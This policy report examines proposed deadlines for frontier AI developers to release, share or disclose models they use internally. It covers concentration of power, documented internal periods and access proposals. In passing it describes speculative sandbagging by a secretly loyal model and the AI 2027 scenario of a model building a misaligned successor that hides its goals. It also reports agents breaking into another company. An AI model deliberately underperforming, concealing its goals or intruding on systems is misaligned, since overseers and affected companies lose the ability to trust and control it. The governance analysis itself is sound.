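# Time limits on keeping frontier AI models internal before release or disclosure

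## What a time limit on internal-only use is, and why it is proposed

A time limit on internal-only use is a proposed cap on how long companies that build the most capable AI models can keep a new model to themselves. These companies usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and often before anyone outside knows it exists. Under the rule, the developer would have to release the model, let named outsiders use it, or declare what it can do by a deadline. Most people who argue for such limits are worried about concentrated power. A company that alone has the best AI could use it to pull further ahead, out of public view, until a handful of executives or officials had abilities that nobody else could match or check.

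### From training to general release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. Its developer trains it by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and each one is a working model that someone could test or use. A model therefore has no single date on which it comes into existence, which makes it hard to decide when a time limit should start.

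The developer then adds safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, that stop the model from helping with certain requests. It also builds a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and so affects what the model can do.

The next step is often internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. For a time limit, a narrower definition works better, one that covers using the model for the company's real work but not testing it. That work can be an employee's occasional query, part of a research project, or a whole project that the model runs by itself. The users may be the entire staff, a few teams or only the leadership.

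Developers usually give outsiders access to a model in stages. A restricted release gives access to selected organisations. General release opens the model to any paying customer or to the public, usually through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The internal-only period runs from the first internal deployment until outsiders get access to the model or are told of it. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use.

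The internal version may also have fewer safeguards than the one customers eventually see. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues suspect that internal models may also have wide access to computing power, code and even their own weights, but acknowledge there is no public evidence either way.

### The argument from concentrated power

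Most of the argument comes from three works published in 2025. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research group Apollo Research, wrote about governing internal deployment in general.

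All three start from the fact that only insiders have the best model for a while. Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced.

Researchers who forecast that the delay will grow give different reasons. Stix and colleagues expect it to grow for commercial reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a developer employs, so once models can do their work, using a model internally may be worth more than selling access to it, which also equips competitors. Kokotajlo puts more weight on leaders' fears. He predicts they will hide a breakthrough to avoid a public backlash, harder racing by rivals and a shutdown by governments. Davidson and his co-authors point to safety, since developers will probably never offer the public an AI that excels at hacking or weapons research.

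In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment, though this is a tiny sample. Interviewees also said that the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

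Next, insiders use the model to build a better one. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), developers already do this, increasingly using highly capable internal models to automate AI research and development. The resulting speedup is a forecast. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given performance) to improve threefold a year, and suppose that an internal model raises this to ninefold. The company would then make a year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed; tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, with a year's progress taking four months. The ninefold figure is an assumption, chosen to give a sense of scale.

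The calculation shows that the same time limit allows a larger gap between internal and public models when progress is faster. On these figures, a developer whose internal models are six months ahead of its public ones has about 1.7 times the public level of algorithmic efficiency at the old pace and 3 times at the new one. Forethought also concludes, without giving figures, that a delay of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability if progress accelerates.

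The lead could also grow without outsiders noticing. Outsiders follow AI progress mainly by using the models that companies sell, which they can't do with a model kept internal. They can also watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, but Stix and colleagues argue that these would not reveal gains that come from better software. Forethought adds that leaders might conceal what their systems can do, and that a model secretly loyal to them might deliberately underperform on tests. Both possibilities are speculative, and the second requires a model far more capable of sustained deception than those of early 2025, when Forethought's report came out.

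The final step, from capability to power, is the most speculative. Davidson and his co-authors reason that if everyone had equally strong AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country because others could hold it in check, but that exclusive access would remove this check. They expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, accelerating progress or government centralisation could leave only one or a few frontier projects. Within a project, security rules may restrict ordinary staff while a chief executive or head of state demands an exemption, and AI systems may replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. Anyone who still had access could hack a military's autonomous weapons, build new ones in secret, or out-plan every opponent in ordinary politics. They state that all of this depends on AI much more advanced than anything available when they wrote.

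Stix and colleagues think a company could also gain this kind of power without anyone planning it. Its vast AI workforce could outcompete human firms in one sector after another, governments could come to depend on its systems, and the company could gain political influence as a result. Kokotajlo doubts that good intentions would help much, because even decent leaders might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it.

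He also has an objection to secrecy that doesn't depend on anyone wanting power. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If a company develops AGI in secret, perhaps a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether it can be trusted, and a similarly small group of company leaders and some officials from the executive branch of the US government will decide which worries to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with unintended goals, run by people who believe it has the intended ones. He estimates that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the problem.

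I would not read any of this as a direct argument for a deadline.

 

Forethought and Kokotajlo call for shared access and public reporting without specifying a number of days. Stix and colleagues make five main recommendations, including oversight bodies and disclosure to selected parties, but none sets a release date. A deadline is one way to act on their concerns, though a company that releases a model keeps some of its advantage because it still owns the data centres. Forethought notes that the danger persists when people share access to a model but only a few have the computing power to get the best out of it.

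The main disagreement is over whether a deadline would make rivals race faster. Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because news of a breakthrough would make rivals hurry and cut corners. He now believes that they are already going about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out regardless. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Someone who thinks rivals could still speed up has much less reason to support a deadline, especially one that gives them access to the model itself.

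### Release, share or declare

A rule-maker can attach three different duties to the same deadline. In the illustrative clauses below, N is a number of days.

A release duty might read: "A developer shall make a frontier model generally available within N days of its first internal deployment." Such a duty does the most to end exclusive access, but it also carries the greatest risk of misuse, because terrorists and hostile states could buy access as well. *Position* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which frontier developers release small "analog" models, capped at a fraction of the full model's size, after a specified lag.

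A sharing duty might require the developer of a frontier model to give accredited researchers at other developers and at independent evaluators use of that model within a set number of days of its first internal deployment. The essay *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* proposes such a rule with effectively no grace period, so a company that deploys a model internally must also serve it to researchers at rival companies. Several organisations then have the capability and can check one another, while the public does not have it. Forethought favours this kind of sharing without public release for dangerous capabilities, with auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government among the recipients. The developer loses its lead, and perhaps everyone is worse off, since the essay concedes that sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short term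 by making lagging firms competitive again.

A declaration duty might read: "Within N days of finding that an internal model has a listed capability, a developer shall report that capability to the regulator." This duty addresses secrecy but leaves the developer with exclusive access to the model, so its value depends on what the regulator or the public can do with the information. Charnock and colleagues sort the information worth disclosing into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the risks of disclosing each.

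### How a limit differs from a review before release

Much of the current policy debate concerns government review of models before release, which sets the earliest date a model can be released. People can easily confuse this with a time limit, which sets the latest date, because both involve a regulator and a number of days.

The United States moved towards pre-release review with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls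 for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for those 30 days. The review lengthens the internal period if it can't run alongside the developer's own preparations.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence that the voluntary scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The public waited those twelve extra days, although it already knew that the model existed. The paper also raises the concern that an administration that helps choose the trusted partners could favour its political allies. This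 is the concentration-of-power argument applied to the state instead of the company.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting, with no public release for a model that fails. A ban on public release does not by itself stop the developer from using the model in-house, so the most dangerous models could be the ones only insiders use. A developer also need not submit a model it never plans to release if only release triggers the review. Some reviews have a deadline, but it applies to the reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a framework in which developers may release a model, but don't have to, if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body, does not finish its evaluation in time.

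### What the law now requires

As of early October 2026, no jurisdiction appears to impose a general deadline for releasing a frontier model. Existing law is more relevant to the prior question of whether internal use counts as deployment. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read to cover internal use. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to systems that a provider supplies "for own use". Stix and colleagues offer this reading as a possible interpretation and do not claim that courts or regulators have adopted it.

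*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that blurred definitions let a company treat a system in daily operational use as exempt research. It adds that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and that they would need oversight powers to get the information oversight depends on. If a regulator doesn't know a model exists, it cannot tell when a time limit that starts at the model's first use has run out.

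## How long frontier models now stay internal

There is little evidence on how long frontier models now stay internal, and people who quote a figure often mean different periods. The relevant dates are first internal deployment, announcement, restricted release and general release. A developer may announce a model months before selling it, or do both on the same day, so the length of the wait depends heavily on which two dates are used.

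### The documented dates

| Model | First internal deployment | Announcement | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | – | December 2024 | – | April 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None planned at announcement |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | – | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) |
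| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | – | By 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Cleared by 8 July 2026 |

A dash marks a date not established here, which leaves open whether the developer has published it somewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the fullest chronology. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. It gave staff an early version on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. It announced this on 7 April, 42 days after widespread internal use began.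 Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the period at "at least six weeks", which is sensible because a smaller team may have had the model earlier.

The public waited longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a newer model, released on 9 June in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights and extra safeguards, went on general release 105 days after staff first got Mythos Preview. The public had then caught up for most work, but not for hacking, the skill that had kept Mythos Preview off the market. Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and so performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. Within days, export controls interrupted access to both new models.

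The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June, put the delay for Mythos Preview at four months and still rising, on the grounds that access for a few partners brings few of the benefits of public access. The internal period for this one model is therefore 42 days, 105 days or more than 120 days, depending on what counts as giving outsiders access.

The o3 dates come from the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), a policy paper arguing that the US government should learn of unreleased models. The paper uses o3 to illustrate why models known only to company staff take time to reach the public. But OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, at the start of the four-month delay, so the model wasn't secret during that time. Someone drafting a time limit would want to know how long OpenAI had used o3 before the announcement, which can't be determined from these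 two dates.

The start date is also missing for Mythos 5. Staff were using it before 9 June, since the card describes work they did with it, including a product engineer's change to Anthropic's coding tool. For GPT-5.6, the dates cover only the twelve days of the partner preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the public could already use. However long Anthropic kept Opus 5 internal, the delay therefore did little to widen the capability gap between internal and public models. Averaging the time spent internal over every release would mix models like Opus 5 with the few that advance the frontier.

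### Older cases, and what outside testing adds

The best-remembered long delays are mostly OpenAI's. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so this count starts earlier than the six months OpenAI reported spending on safety work and refinement. Buck also says OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. That may be the age of a method more than of the model OpenAI released.

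When the start of internal use is unknown, the date of outside testing gives a model's minimum age, since the developer must have had a version of the model by then. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects such dates from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections, so anyone relying on a particular date should check the original source.

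| Model | Outside testers' access, earliest listed date | General release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |

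These minimums are weak because they show only that a checkpoint existed, not whether employees were using it for real work. They are also short because developers bring testers in late. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The table is therefore not evidence that Anthropic held Opus 4.6 for only twelve days.

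### Estimates of how far ahead insiders are

Because so few start dates are known, people rely on estimates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months pass between when a capability first exists and when it is announced. GPT-4, at about seven months, fits that range, while o1, at ten, falls just outside it. Mythos Preview looks much quicker at 42 days, but Kokotajlo's estimate starts from an earlier point, since a capability can exist in a checkpoint for some time before the company opens the model to its staff.

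The America First Policy Institute says that undisclosed models were "about two months" ahead of public ones in capability as of early 2026. It doesn't explain whether the figure comes from benchmark scores, release dates, conversations with staff or something else. Until someone produces the underlying measurement, a drafter should treat the figure as an assertion by an organisation that wants these models disclosed.

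Buck gives a similar figure in his post, 2.5 months, but he is estimating something else, so it doesn't confirm the institute's two months. The figure is his median guess at how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job inside a frontier company. He reports that company staff he asked gave similar answers. By useful he means useful for making AI safe, and he ranks early knowledge of model capabilities below knowledge of how companies train their models to behave. He hears a lot of industry gossip, so a less well-connected outsider would presumably be further behind.

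Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that at the start of April 2026 the 80% time horizon was a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes four times out of five. If, for illustration, the horizon doubles every four months, going from 1.2 hours to 1.8 takes 4 × log₂(1.8/1.2), or about 2.3 months, and going from 1.1 to 1.9 takes about 3.2 months.

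The estimates of the capability gap for early 2026 are roughly two to three months. That is only slightly reassuring, because the Redwood figures are guesses made before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and their author has since revised his views. The institute's figure has no visible basis. As recently as 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free.

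### The 49-day figure

R&D World (2026) reported in June that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. This figure measures the time between releases, not how long each model stayed internal. R&D World credits it to "one tracker", which it doesn't name, and doesn't explain which releases counted as frontier.

Even if the figure is right, it measures how often models come out, not how long each one is held before release. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally every C days and releases each one L days later. The public always has what insiders had L days ago, whatever C is. C affects only the number of unreleased models in use at one time, which averages L/C. If two companies each release a model every 49 days, one that holds each model for 42 days has about one unreleased model at a time, while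 one that holds each for 180 days has between three and four.

Developers can therefore release models often and still keep each one internal for a long time. A drafter who set the limit at 49 days because developers release models that often would not know whether developers already complied.

### What shortens the period and what lengthens it

Companies need revenue, and they earn little from a model that customers can't use. This was the most common argument for public release in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), raised in 10 of 25 interviews. One participant, a startup founder, thought researchers overrate the chance of secrecy because they forget that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Companies also face pressure from competitors. Buck doubts that OpenAI could still keep a leading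 model internal for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, and thinks companies now release most models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them.

The participants nonetheless leaned towards secrecy for models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers, with three of those six predicting that companies would differ. By "internal" they generally meant withheld from public or commercial release, though not necessarily from governments. The paper also reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments, a looser prediction that more people could accept.

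Field and colleagues held the interviews in August and September 2025, months before Mythos Preview. They invited 182 people and recruited partly from authors who had written about self-improving AI, so the sample probably over-represents people who take that prospect seriously. An AI model sorted the answers into categories. Nobody gave a number of days, so the study is evidence about whether informed people expected the internal period to lengthen or shorten, and the reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages.

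Participants raised the fear of helping competitors in twelve interviews and limited computing power in ten, since chips that serve customers aren't available for research. One participant supposed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would prefer to sell access only if prices were very high. In six interviews, participants raised security or the spread of capabilities. One worry was distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A participant expected developers to respond by never releasing their largest models and instead selling cheaper models distilled from them.

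Much of the current delay has more ordinary causes. The America First Policy Institute attributes weeks of it to teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, improving its performance on important tasks, and building the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run. The infrastructure work probably adds more delay for the largest models. In April 2026, Redwood Research described Mythos as substantially more expensive to run than earlier models.

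For Mythos-level models, safeguards seem to have been the main obstacle to release. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that, the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was promising the public such a model with "highly robust safeguards". The finished safeguards included classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation attempts and frontier AI development. The last two protect against copying and faster AI development, which might otherwise persuade a developer to keep a model internal. If these classifiers work, building them delays one release but makes later ones easier. Anthropic also noted that it chose to withhold Mythos Preview from general release although its own safety policy did not require this, so another developer with the same model might have released it.

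In June 2026, the US government delayed public access to frontier models through export controls on Anthropic's models and the staged launch of GPT-5.6. Many interviewees had imagined the opposite. In seven interviews, participants suggested that the state would stop companies from keeping research-capable models to themselves, and one pictured an FBI raid. The voluntary 30-day review under the June executive order, which R&D World describes as "down from 90", could lengthen the delay further. A deadline may therefore penalize companies for a delay that the government partly caused.

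Buck expects insiders' information advantage to shrink in the near term as competition speeds up releases, then perhaps to grow a great deal once a company's AI accelerates its own research enough to put it safely ahead of competitors. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening already, because programmes that give selected partners early access have added a stage before general release. Both could be right, since ordinary upgrades may be coming out faster while the few models with dangerous skills wait longer.

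### What is missing from the record

Developers supply nearly all of these dates, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Even exact dates can refer to different versions of a model. Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview, while most of the evaluations in its system card used the final one. The 42 days therefore cover a period when the model was still changing, and a company that wanted a shorter figure could start counting from a later version.

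The bigger gap is models that are never released. If a company used a model internally for a year and then retired it without disclosing it, the model would appear in neither table, which biases the observed periods downwards. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026, but these don't establish when anyone first used the model. It also points to Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. The company may have nothing notable internally, or it may have a model well ahead of its rivals, and a count that starts from releases can't be used to determine which.

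## Proposals to make developers release or share a model by a deadline

A duty to release or share models could cover even those a developer never meant to sell, which don't appear in a list of release dates. The proposals differ mainly in who would get access, which determines what advantage the developer would lose. If rival companies get the model, its developer can no longer use it to do faster research than they can. A developer that shares the model with auditors keeps its commercial lead but is no longer the only judge of whether the model is safe.

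Few of the proposals set a deadline in the ordinary sense. Under most of them, access would begin on the day the developer's staff start using the model, or earlier.

### Release to the public

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes the earliest deadline. A footnote recommends that companies release any model nearly or fully able to automate AI research before they use it internally for that research. The rule sets no number of days. A company could take as long as it liked over safeguards, but it couldn't use the model to build a successor in the meantime. Because delay would slow its own research, the company would have a reason to hurry even without a regulator enforcing a time limit.

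The argument for the rule is that a disaster may become hard to stop before the dangerous model is released. A model that does AI research by itself could have unintended goals that nobody notices, and then build a more capable successor that shares them. Testing the successor before its public release may come too late, because it may be able to pass as safe, and competition will push the company to release it. In AI 2027, a scenario by the same organisation, a model called Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, in late 2027. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although its descendants don't kill anyone until 2030. Under the proposed rule, outsiders could have examined Agent-4 before it started work on Agent-5. They might still have missed the problem, since a model that can hide its goals from its makers can perhaps hide them from everyone else.

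The essay argues for a full public release because broad use reveals a model's abilities and makes the public aware of them. Broad use also allows misuse, which may justify exceptions. Rivals could also use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, though its guess is that the benefits outweigh it.

Classifiers that block frontier AI research, like those Anthropic built for Fable 5, would reduce that drawback, but they would also withhold the ability that made the model so valuable to insiders. A developer could sell a blocked version, technically comply with the rule, and remain the only company able to use the model for that research. A drafter who wants to remove this advantage therefore has to specify whether a blocked version counts as released.

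Kokotajlo has also suggested a broader rule, under which the public must have API access to any model that any employee can use, whether or not the model can do AI research. Read literally, this would include every checkpoint that an engineer opens for a test, so a workable version would probably have to apply only once a model is deployed internally. The proposal does not specify what a company may charge for access.

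### Access for researchers and auditors

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo makes a more cautious proposal, under which a company would give at least ten thousand outside researchers, such as academics, API access to every model it is still using internally. The company would monitor them heavily and allow them to use the models only for red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). There would be no grace period, and access would last as long as the company kept using the model. He suggests this as a voluntary commitment that governments could back with regulation.

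The large number of researchers matters because so few insiders do this work. If 50 people inside a company study a model's safety, 10,000 outsiders would be 200 times as many. Even if only one in ten outsiders does serious work, that is 20 times as many, within Kokotajlo's estimate of ten to a thousand times more brainpower.

Monitoring 10,000 people looks feasible. If each ran 20 sessions a day, software could screen all 200,000 sessions while human reviewers read one in a thousand, or 200 a day. But the company would then be reading the work of people who are looking for its mistakes, so it might be better for an independent body to hold the logs.

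Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this downside, since he thinks China will find out anyway. This argument is less convincing for rival American companies, which presumably can't spy as well as a state. Ten thousand researchers could give them useful hints about which research directions work. The proposal also leaves the big decisions with the same few people, as he acknowledges, although a much wider group would inform them.

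The essay *Model access for third-parties*, written in late June 2026, argues that safety researchers and auditors should be able to use the best models for their own work, as well as to study them. If AI can do much of the safety work, outside groups could spend billions of dollars on it, but the money will buy far less if insiders have a much better model. The author thinks that closing this gap might be worth more than increasing the staff of outside organisations tenfold.

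The proposed recipients include evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, forecasters, academic labs, grantmakers, and people building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The author says wider access might be good but leaves out the public because public access raises different strategic questions. The author also excludes trailing AI companies, because they have their own models and sharing with them is more contentious, and most governments, because they have their own ways of putting pressure on developers.

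The author lists five sources of unequal access, in descending order of expected severity. A deadline would deal with only some of them.

| Source | How it disadvantages outsiders | What a deadline would do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | They never get the best models, or only partners such as the military do | End it, if the duty covers models the developer doesn't plan to sell |
| Deployment lag | They get a model later than staff | Cap the lag |
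| Safeguards | They face refusals that staff don't | Nothing, unless the rule covers safeguards |
| Cost and rate limits | They can't run the model as much as staff can | Nothing, unless the rule covers price and volume |
| Elicitation techniques | They can't fine-tune the model (train it further) for their own tasks | Nothing, unless the rule requires access to these tools |

The author puts non-release first because they think it more likely than not that companies will not widely deploy superhuman AI researchers before building superintelligence. Delaying release was fairly harmless when successive models were similar, but the same delay would slow outsiders' research much more if progress accelerated.

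The author expects safeguards to matter less, having seen no complaints from safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work. Several people replied with that complaint. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge issue for their team's research, and another said that Apollo did not have access to Fable 5 without its strict limits on AI research. METR, however, had publicly stated that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 without those restrictions for testing before release. The replies come from a small group of specialists, but these are the people the proposal is meant to help, so a drafter should probably take safeguards more seriously than the author does. Developers could check the identity of trusted users and give them a less restricted version.

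The author asks companies to serve these groups without a markup and hopes philanthropists will pay the rest. This could become expensive if each answer requires more and more computing. Some donors could hedge against that by investing in computing companies, whose value should rise as the cost does.

The author doubts that fine-tuning access would make much difference to researchers who only want the model's help. It matters more to those studying the model itself. One person replied that these researchers may need to retrain the model, inspect its internal workings, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues. A rule that guarantees only ordinary API access would therefore help researchers who use the model much more than those who study it.

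The list of recipients is the hardest part to write into law. "People trying to make the future go well" is not a legal category, and a company that chooses the recipients can choose friendly ones. It would be least likely to choose a group trying to prove that the company is reckless, even though that group would need the model most. An independent accrediting body would help, but companies and officials would have reason to lobby it because its decisions would be worth a lot of money and influence.

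Forethought avoids choosing one group for everything by matching recipients to capabilities:

- Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, with no wide sharing.
- People securing critical systems would get hacking capabilities first, especially inside AI companies and the armed forces, before any wider release.
- Employees and auditors would get AI research capabilities, so that nobody could build secretly loyal models that others can't detect.
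- Most people would get strategic planning capabilities. If these proved too dangerous for the public, recipients would still include every political party and foreign governments.

Davidson and his co-authors weigh the risk of a coup against the risk that terrorists or hostile states get the capability. They strongly oppose giving access to only one actor. They are also wary of giving access to nobody, because anyone who got around the restrictions would then be the only actor with access.

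Their advice on AI research is far more restrictive than a rule requiring public release. This matters because AI research is the capability most likely to help a leading company pull further ahead. Auditors can look for secret loyalties, but they don't stop the company from using its model to outpace everyone else. The division by capability is also hard to apply, because a single model can have all four. Anthropic's split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggests that a developer can separate out hacking, at least while the classifiers work.

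### Access for rival developers

Internal model transparency is a proposed rule that would open companies' internal models to researchers at rival companies. Its main purpose is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research.

In a hypothetical case, Google DeepMind concentrates on science and Anthropic on coding. DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for scientific research and a B- for coding. Anthropic's Claude reaches an A- in coding, and Anthropic uses it to build a new Claude that gets an A+ in science. Anthropic has then beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's speciality because it had a better research tool. The same could happen in any field, so every company has to automate AI research or lose to one that does.

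Suppose DeepMind's researchers can use the same Claude and also have better data on scientific tasks, which the rule doesn't make them share. They combine the two and build the better science model. DeepMind free-rides on Anthropic's spending, but Anthropic can't use DeepMind's data. If companies expect this, each will spend less on coding models and more on things it can keep to itself. Progress in automating research then slows, even though no one has ordered a slowdown.

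Some evidence suggests that companies value this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool before GPT-5 launched. A rule of this kind would forbid such a cutoff for models the developer uses internally.

Whether free-riding would slow the race depends on how much a coding model earns from customers. Suppose one costs $10 billion to develop, brings in $7 billion from customers, and gives its developer a lead over rivals worth $6 billion. Without the rule, the company gets $13 billion of value for $10 billion and builds the model. With the rule, the lead disappears, and the company won't spend $10 billion to earn $7 billion. But if customers would pay $12 billion, the company builds the model either way, and the rule mainly gives its rivals a better tool.

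The author concedes that coding models are a huge source of revenue and that the rule weakens only one motive for building them. A company would also still gain something from faster research when its rivals gain equally, because it could sell better products sooner. Because of these motives, spending would probably fall less than the example suggests.

The example also depends on DeepMind's data staying scarce. If Claude could generate equally good scientific tasks, Anthropic would no longer need DeepMind's collection. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the shared model, so the rule could shift competition towards chips, which would favour the richest companies.

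The author concedes that the rule would accelerate AI development in the short term. Lagging companies would get better tools as soon as it took effect, because the shared models already exist and their developers have already paid for them. Any slowdown would come later, when companies planned their next models and spent less on them. Sharing would also leave more companies near the frontier, and the author thinks a deliberate slowdown is easier to arrange when there are fewer. If AI research is only a year or two from full automation, the early acceleration may matter more than the later restraint.

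Rivals might also use a shared model for more than help with research. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that several reports attribute part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which needs more or less unrestricted API access. Under a sharing duty, a rival could distill a model before it goes on sale. That would prevent a monopoly, but it would also make developing the original model less profitable, which the proposal's author might welcome but investors would not.

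Internal model transparency seems easier to justify as a way to spread power than as a way to slow the race. If rivals get every model that a company uses to build the next one, the company will struggle to pull far ahead, regardless of how the rule affects spending. But the rule protects only the companies on the list of recipients, and the author hasn't decided who should be on it.

Rivals could also look for safety problems, and the author would consider adding trusted evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, including an internal research-only model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The author suggests that safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind could have found problems that OpenAI missed. They might have, but under a rule without advance access they would have started looking on the same day that OpenAI's staff began using the model.

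A US law alone would cover most of the race that worries the author, but it would let Chinese developers catch up. The author thinks China might join a wider agreement, because whichever side is behind benefits from sharing. Each side would only need to check that the other was serving its internal models. Testing whether a particular model is available is easy, but it is much harder to establish that no better model is running elsewhere.

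### Making the research itself public

Internal model transparency shares the finished model but lets the developer keep its methods secret. AI 2040, a plan by the AI Futures Project, instead recommends "total research transparency" as part of an agreement between the United States and China to control AI development. Almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs would become public immediately. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models, including unfinished checkpoints, so there would be no internal-only period for a deadline to limit.

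The weights and customers' data would stay secure. One safeguard is a limit of about one megabyte per second on data leaving a research data centre. Copying a two-terabyte model would then take about 23 days even if it used the whole connection, which gives the people guarding the weights time to notice a theft. Ordinary customers would keep access to frontier models, with stricter logging for dangerous uses.

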